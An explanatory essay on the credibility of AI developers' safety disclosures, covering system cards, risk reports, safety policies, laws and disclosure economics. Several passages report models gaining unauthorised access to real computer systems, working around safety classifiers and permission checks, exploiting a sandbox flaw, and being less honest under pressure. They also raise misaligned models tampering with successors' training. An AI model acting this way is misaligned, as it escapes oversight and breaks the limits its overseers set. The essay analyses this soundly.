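# Credibility of periodic safety disclosures by AI developers

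## What AI developers report, and what would make a report credible

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish reports on how dangerous those models are and how the companies try to prevent harm. A report might give the results of tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, describe the filters meant to stop this, and explain why the company decided to release the model. Publishing these reports on a fixed schedule, or with every new model, is called periodic disclosure.

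AI developers write safety disclosures about their own products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both earn money from the systems whose risks they assess. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies, while the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

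### The documents

| Document | When it appears | What it contains | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | With a model | Intended uses, test results and known limits, originally in a page or two | People choosing or using the model |
| System card | With each major release | Test results, safeguards, reasons for release | Customers, researchers, journalists, regulators |
| Safety framework | Once, with later revisions | Which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, and what it will do when it finds them | Staff, policymakers, outside critics |
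| Risk report | Every few months | An argument about how much risk all the company's models pose | Outside experts, policymakers |
| Results page | Continuously | Current test scores, with corrections | Researchers, customers |
| Incident report | After something goes wrong | What happened and what the company will change | The people affected, the public |

A developer's safety framework sets the terms for most of its other safety disclosures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the company's Preparedness Framework to three new models, treating all of them as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and none as High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, and its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, sets out how the company meets its legal duties.

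A system card covers more than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, covers both the model's safety training and the product around it, such as the sealed environment in which the coding agent runs and the controls on its network access. People still use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a correction from "model card" to "system card" in the company's own text.

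Cards have also become less final. OpenAI now keeps its cards on a website, the Deployment Safety Hub, and edits them there. On September 22, 2026, it revised some health scores for its GPT-6 Astra model because it had misconfigured the original tests, and a week later it added an appendix on a new product (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has separate pages on topics such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations, and whether the model obeys restrictions.

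Incident reports have no fixed schedule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed up the company's disclosure, a month earlier, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Outsiders can publish such reports too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests of a Claude model that August.

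### A system card from September 2026

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas: the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its makers and users intend), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. Alignment takes up nearly fifty pages and capabilities about forty. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside groups contributed some.

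The section on biological and chemical weapons shows how such a card uses test results to reach a verdict. Anthropic says a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Biology experts who worked with the model rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and none put it at the level of a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

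Anthropic concluded from these results that it should treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities and that the model falls short of CB-2, a judgement it holds "with some uncertainty". It had no formula for getting from the scores to that conclusion. A reader might give more weight to the crop exercise than Anthropic did, and the card contains enough detail to argue the point. But the reader can't repeat the work, because much of it used a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

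The card includes many findings that are unfavorable to Anthropic. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks. An outside tester also caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, is similarly mixed. In one set of agent tests, that model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

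### From model cards to scheduled reports

The original model card was much smaller. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, usually dated to its publication in 2019), Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to attach a standard record to each model so that users, policymakers and other developers could compare models. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), lists the nine headings, which cover basic facts about the model, its intended use, the factors and measures by which the developer judged it, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice for users. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned about fairness and wanted error rates for separate demographic groups. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiles and a detector of toxic comments, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in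 shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).

By 2020, AI companies had begun to announce ethical principles that outsiders could not check. A report that year by Miles Brundage and many co-authors proposed ten mechanisms for making such claims verifiable. Four were institutional: third-party audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for finding bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents. Three concerned software, such as audit trails, and three concerned hardware and computing power, including public funding so that academics could test industry's claims.

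OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was among the first for a large language model, and the practice spread. That July, several leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes one of these, to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The wording was ambiguous about timing, and in 2025 some people used it to defend Google, which had released a model weeks before publishing its safety results.

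Reports on each release do not cover models that a company uses internally and never sells, and they contain little about how the risks of many models add up. Anthropic piloted a broader format in 2025. It removed some text from the public version but let an internal review team and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, read the full report and comment on the redactions (Anthropic, 2025). Its next such report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, was still tied to one release, and Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". Later in February 2026, Anthropic published the first report in a regular series, assessing catastrophic risk from its AI systems as a whole. The second followed on August 14. It is 186 pages long, and the series should continue every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment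 concerns* (2026).

These reports are structured more as arguments than as lists of test results. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, each graded only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger grade makes sense if the four are reasonably independent of one another, so a critic can challenge the third claim by disputing their independence.

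One drawback of the schedule is that reports can be out of date when they appear. The August report covered events up to July 15, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents at length, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Between risk reports, Anthropic uses each system card to say whether the new model changes the latest report's assessment. OpenAI's cards are still tied to its releases.

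### Credibility, transparency and trust

A report is credible when readers have good reason to believe it, because a false one would probably be discovered or would harm its author. This differs from transparency, which is how much the author discloses. A lift certificate contains almost no information, yet passengers have reason to believe it if an inspector who signs falsely stands to lose a licence. A company could publish a 200-page system card and still leave out the worst result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information on AI generally rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or lets an outsider tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of the missing detail is confidential for good reasons, so more openness can't fully solve the problem.

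Trust is different again, because readers can feel it with or without grounds. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could change the policy's contents at any time, "all of which means the central principle is trust". Anthropic does not ask for quite that much trust. In the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, its first annual account of progress towards its charter, co-founder Daniela Amodei wrote of that progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

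### Three tests

The most direct test of a report is its accuracy, which means whether later checks agree with it. This test is hard to apply to a rating such as "low", which refers to the chance of a catastrophe, because a year without a catastrophe does little to confirm it. Outsiders or the company itself can later check narrower claims about test scores, which safeguards were running, and what the monitoring covered, and these sometimes turn out to be wrong. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, describes how the company retroactively worsened an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it found a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company disclosed the error in its next report, which makes the earlier report less credible but the series somewhat more so.

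A company's safety reports are more credible if it publishes bad news, or changes a decision, when it would rather not. Anthropic's August report did contain bad news, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But embarrassment does little harm to a company that releases its product anyway, and a company can choose which embarrassing facts to publish. A delayed product is stronger evidence. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause surely costs Anthropic money, but Amodei announced it in an essay, and to count it as support for the reports' credibility, one would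 want to know that their findings had led to it.

Disclosures can also be judged by whether informed readers change their minds, and whether they are right to. Mowshowitz at first doubted that periodic risk reports would be worth much. After reading the August one he wrote "It turns out I was wrong", because Anthropic had revealed things, some of them alarming, that it did not have to. He called the report a moderately positive update, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That is a large assumption, and nothing in the report itself could confirm it. Changes in readers' behaviour are easier to count than changes of mind but harder to interpret. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. The cards may have helped people understand the model better, or people may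 simply have liked the look of a well-documented page.

### What people expect of the reports

The most hopeful view is that regular reporting makes a company more honest. Staff have to collect the facts for each report, and anyone can compare this year's report with last year's. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves old goals in their original wording, which makes it harder for the company to deny having set them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic promised with "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it would have an internal method of finding jailbreaks as good as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. It declared the goal met in October. Transformer adds that outside experts who can see how a company tests its models may spot mistakes that even a well-meaning company would miss.

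Others see the reports mostly as a display of responsibility. A company can have a team and a template for producing the document while making its decisions elsewhere and for other reasons, which students of organisations call decoupling. Mowshowitz praised the August report, but he also supplies much of the evidence for this view. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's November card includes a lot that must be there "in case something goes wrong" and that looks just as one would expect. In *GPT 5.5*, he called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy". He was harsher about an Anthropic card that described a change to the threshold for novel weapons as a clarification. The change made the threshold harder to reach, and the company's own policy document called it a revision, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Readers learn little from a report that a model is below a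 threshold if the company can move the threshold when the model approaches it.

A third group thinks the reports are worth something only if outsiders verify them. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer, "The AI companies kind of both do the homework and grade the homework." Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information, including staff interviews and model internals, and they rank audits at four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Verification also produces a second document that the public has to believe. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, based on internal data and interviews. Sam McCandlish,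 an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. According to ETV Bharat, he also said that the company had redacted a lot, and he acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

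## What company policies and laws require to be reported

The companies wrote most of the rules behind these reports themselves, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. The third section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, covers who signs a risk report, how old its information may be, and when an outsider has to review it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union add other duties, but they rely heavily on what the companies have already promised.

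### Anthropic's rules for risk reports

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not guarantee that the report is complete about anything after that date. The August report's coverage date was 30 days before publication. The next report is due by the middle of February 2027.

Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, relaxing a rule it had just broken. The company said the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, which may well be right.

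Anthropic's risk reports must cover every model that the public can use. They must also cover a model used only by Anthropic's staff if the company has determined that its risks, from misalignment or from automating AI research, significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model is this much riskier than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, so taking longer to reach the determination gives it more time to publish.

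In its risk reports, Anthropic must describe the threats it considered, the evidence about each model, and the safeguards in place. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe what has happened since the previous report, including how its practices have changed, which internal models it has started using, and which of its safety goals it missed. These updates are probably the most useful part for a sceptical reader, because they offer a way to check the previous report. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next risk report, so a reader might learn of a lapse months after it happened.

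Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether the company should go ahead with its plans. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to choose some of the company's directors. The officer is Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He and the chief executive are both co-founders of Anthropic, so two co-founders ordinarily make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is good enough.

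The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would impose much of the risk anyway. If Anthropic relies on that argument and judges the industry's overall risk to be high, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

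Anthropic must also give the full report to at least 200 employees, and employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Before July, Anthropic had promised the full report to all staff with regular security clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the reports were right. The review could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time and with the proper signatures even if that report badly underestimated the risk.

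### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic can redact a report for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, or for other reasons. Since July it has had to disclose every redaction, and it aims to briefly justify each one.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Outside readers can't easily tell whether it is, because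 they don't know what is missing. Anthropic addresses this by allowing employees who have seen the full version to object.

The threshold for automated research is also hard to apply. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. "Dramatically" means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so the threshold requires roughly an 81-fold gain in one year. In July Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without the use of AI.

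On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It said it had based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said its view was that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses a single model while the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading.

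They do make it unclear whether the rule on outside review applies. The rule covers reports that include a highly capable model, and a company whose research as a whole has crossed the threshold might argue that none of its existing models has. Elsewhere in the policy, a table of what Anthropic plans to do once it meets the threshold includes publishing risk reports "subject to external review" by a qualified and disinterested party, with no mention of redactions. A footnote describes the table as a summary of commitments made in other sections, which suggests that the narrower rule still applies. The next risk report should show which reading Anthropic has adopted.

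Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a public or private review regardless of what the models can do. Anthropic has also sought reviews voluntarily. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the writing of version 3.0, has defended the high threshold for mandatory review by arguing that outside review is high-stakes and experimental, so the company should practise before binding itself. He also conceded that the threshold would ideally be somewhat lower.

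The rules for choosing a reviewer are fairly strict. Neither the organisation nor the people doing the work can have a financial interest in Anthropic, the people can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there, and the Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer gets the report with only the redactions required by law or needed to protect Anthropic's legal rights. It can publish any criticism as long as it doesn't disclose confidential information, which includes a model's architecture, cost and size. The timing is weaker, because the chief executive has already approved the report by the time the reviewer's public comments are due. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and asks for public comments 30 days after that. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

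### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic can change all of these rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a log of the changes, by the day it takes effect. It revised the policy four times between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and two of those revisions changed the threshold for automated research.

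The February rewrite made a much larger change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the situation people worry about most, in which several companies have similarly capable models and at least one of them is careless.

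The old pledge had an escape clause from the first version of the policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the clause to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund still think that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it.

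Critics mostly object to the broken promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the pledge and that dropping it would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund also worried that some would weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the risk reports. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*) that Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy rapidly. That is true, but people who expected revisions may not have expected Anthropic to drop the pledge.

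Karnofsky replies that a company that pauses alone hands the lead to less careful developers. He thinks the unilateral pledge was a mistake from the start, and he wishes the original policy had not given so strong an impression of one. He also thinks the pledge was bad for honesty. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so its staff had a strong reason to find that the model had not. Karnofsky expects candid risk reports to be easier to write without that requirement.

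I would put more weight on this last argument than on the rest, but it has a cost.

Under the old policy, an announcement by Anthropic that a model had crossed a threshold would have been easy to believe, because it would have had such serious consequences for the company. Under the new policy the consequences are milder, so Anthropic is more likely to make such an announcement, and the announcement is weaker evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. The November determination fits Karnofsky's prediction, since Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold that the old policy would have given it reasons to avoid. But Anthropic made that declaration in a prospectus, where American companies can be liable to investors for false statements, so fear of lawsuits might explain its candour just as well.

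Anthropic has since slowed down, though no pledge required it to. It paused general releases in November and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Eadicicco reports that Amodei called this six-week delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks it should. This shows that a company can pause without a binding rule, but outsiders still have little basis for predicting when it will do so again.

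### What other developers promise

Eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted safety frameworks by March 2026, according to Williams and Freund, but no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed, or covered its internal models, in the structured way that Anthropic's risk reports do. The others mostly tie disclosure to model releases or leave it to their own discretion.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deployment with each major release, and to describe the safeguards on any model it rated High. It could redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform governments if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a material risk to public safety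 that the company had not mitigated. xAI's August 2025 framework listed information that the company "may" publish. Readers can tell that OpenAI has broken its promise if a major model appears without test results, but a breach is much harder to identify when a company has said only that it "aims" to disclose something or "may" do so.

### What the law adds

Three sets of rules turn some of these voluntary practices into duties for the largest developers.

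| Rule | When it applies | What the public gets | What the government gets | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From January 1, 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | A report on each model, updated at least every six months for the most capable ones, with some exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
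| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 bears most directly on credibility because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This protects honest mistakes, but it would make it hard to penalise a company for an optimistic judgement, such as rating a risk "low". The maximum fine is tiny compared with Anthropic's stock market value, which Eadicicco reports was roughly $1.3 trillion, so the threat of a public finding that a company lied probably matters more than the fine.

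The law also leaves much of the framework's content to the developer. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, unlike its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the scaling policy, with nothing binding on internal deployments. If he is right, Anthropic could drop the promises that outsiders find most useful, such as a public risk report every few months, without breaking its legal framework. The ban on false statements would still apply to anything it published.

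The European Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic, which dropped a similar pledge in February, has signed the Code. But signatories define acceptable risk for themselves, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office. Most of the evidence about whether they have done so honestly goes to that office, not to the public.

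Other proposals would add outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would set up a state register of AI auditors. These bills address a problem that Anthropic also notes in its policy, the lack of well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing risk reports.

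The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. Congress could also weaken the state laws. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with legislators that would have overridden significant parts of state law, which was among Calvin's complaints. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei has since said he opposes broad pre-emption of the states.

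### Models that never reach a release day

Release-day reports miss models that never go on sale, and they can come late for the others, because a developer's staff may have used a model for months before customers get it. These gaps matter because two of the risks that Anthropic takes most seriously can arise entirely inside the company. A misaligned model with wide access could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge their safety. A model that speeds up research could bring on other dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

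These risks depend on how a company uses a model, how much access the model has and how closely the company monitors it, and all three can change without a release. This is the main argument for scheduled reports. For example, Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system it called Model 2, and a policy of reporting only on releases would not have required that. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, although a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

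Scheduled reports have gaps too. If Anthropic began using a new model internally the day after a coverage date, and did not judge it risky enough for a separate analysis, the next report might not appear for about seven months. Several newer models could have replaced it by then. Shorter intervals would help, but Anthropic's experience with three-monthly testing suggests they might also produce thinner reports. A sensible compromise would be to keep the schedule and add a report whenever a company gives a model substantially more autonomy or access. Anthropic's 30-day rule partly does this, but it depends on a judgement about the model's risk rather than an event that others could observe.

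Amodei now wants the law to cover models used inside the major developers. In his November 30 essay, he called for stronger risk assessments that include these models, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, Eadicicco reports. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This gives its staff a fixed period for checks, but outsiders can tell whether Anthropic kept to it only if the company reports the dates.

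### Private briefings

Much of what developers disclose never reaches the public. Anthropic's board receives each risk report and the internal criticism of it, as well as quarterly updates on alleged breaches of the policy. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also had to brief the Trust regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and its risk analysis. California exempts the summaries of internal risk from its public records law, and the EU's AI Office receives model reports in confidence.

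There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A company can tell a regulator exactly how someone got past its biological weapons filters, but publishing the same account would help the next attacker. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study of Anthropic's research on similar grounds, arguing that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reports. A private briefing also lets the listener ask questions, which can expose a weak argument faster than a long report.

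The public can't check what a company says in a private briefing. Independent researchers can't compare the briefing with the published report to see whether the company told the two audiences different things. They also don't know whether the people briefed understood what they heard or objected to it. Calvin's list of complaints includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' intrusions into real computer systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Critics could dispute its explanation because they had seen it, whereas a misleading answer in a closed briefing might have gone unchallenged.

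A private briefing is worth more to the public when the recipient can act on it. California's attorney general can sue over a false statement, and the AI Office can demand more information and seek a fine. Anthropic's Trust can order an outside review, but it can also keep that review private. Boards, trustees and regulators could modestly improve on this by publishing the date and subject of each briefing, and whether they were satisfied with it, without revealing the contents.

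## What theory says about believing a self-written report

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied situations where a seller knows how good a product is, the buyers don't, and the seller decides what to tell them. A developer reporting on its own AI model is in a similar position to the seller, with regulators, customers and the public in place of the buyers. How much they should believe depends mainly on whether they can check what the developer says and notice when it leaves something out.

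### When silence gives a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't get away with a lie, because buyers can count the apples later, but he can be vague. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should assume exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number, even if it is low.

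Economists call this process unravelling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs too. The average among the remaining students then falls to 2.45, which gives those above 2.45 a reason to reveal their grades, and this continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by doing so.

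If AI reports worked like Grossman's apple market, readers would assume terrible results when a developer left its biological weapons tests out of a system card. In that market, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying. By that reasoning, the ban on materially false statements in California's SB 53 would achieve most of the law's effect even without its disclosure requirements.

The result depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that checking a claim is free and objective. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A score of 0.81 on a virology task is something like the diamond's weight, at least for someone who can rerun the task on the same version of the model, while a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" is closer to the doctor's claim.

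Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a customer, and made explicit that the customer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as each separate fact. Such a customer adopts what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Readers of AI reports usually can't verify that a report is complete, because they see the tests a company chose to publish but have no list of the tests it ran.

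Milgrom also considered a customer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, so a customer who hears five facts should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of the five. Many people learn about a 200-page system card from its summary or a news story, and a company can mislead them by choosing what to put in the summary, even if the full card hides nothing.

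### Why companies can stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure harms the company, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the company wants readers to estimate it as high as possible, and publishing does the company harm equal to 0.1 on the same scale. The company will then withhold any result below 0.2. Readers who see no result will estimate 0.1, the average of the withheld results. A company with a result of exactly 0.2 does equally well if it publishes, because 0.2 minus the harm of 0.1 is also 0.1. If the harm is 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

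Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites Verrecchia's later result that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because silence then hurts them more. Better safety tests might therefore make reports more complete as well as more accurate.

AI companies often cite competition as a reason for redactions, and sometimes they are surely right. Smith's lecture suggests asking whether a company's good news is also good news for its rivals. A company that announces it has cut its own costs may deter rivals, while one that announces strong demand may attract them. Some safety findings can attract rivals in the same way. For example, a finding that a model can do much of a research team's work warns the public but also encourages other developers. However, a company can also cite competition to hide an embarrassing result.

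Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that competitors couldn't use, such as earnings forecasts. One explanation is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has the information. A manager without a forecast can't prove it, so if a manager with a bad forecast keeps quiet, outsiders can't tell the two apart. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

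To apply it to AI, keep the scale of 0 to 1 but suppose that publishing is free. Readers think there is a probability *p* that the company has test results. The company withholds results below some cutoff *t* and publishes the rest. At the cutoff it must be indifferent between the two, so *t* has to equal the readers' estimate of safety when they see no results. Their estimate is an average over companies with no results, whose models have an average safety of 1/2, and companies hiding results below *t*, whose models average *t*/2:

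t = [(1 − p)·1/2 + p·t·t/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Multiplying out gives

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

| Chance that the company has results (*p*) | Cutoff below which it hides them (*t*) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When *p*, the probability that a company has a test result, is 0.5, a company with a bad result of 0.1 can say nothing and readers will rate its model at 0.41. When *p* is 0.9, they will rate it at only 0.24. A fixed schedule of tests and reports raises *p*. If a company has publicly promised to run a particular test every six months, readers can be fairly sure that it has the result when the report is due, so it can hide less by leaving the result out.

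The schedule has to be very reliable, though. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changes the share of all companies that hide a result, from 21% to 22%, because more companies have something to hide. The share falls to 9% when *p* reaches 0.99. Each *p* applies only to a particular test, so readers can't tell from an on-time risk report whether the company also ran a test it never promised.

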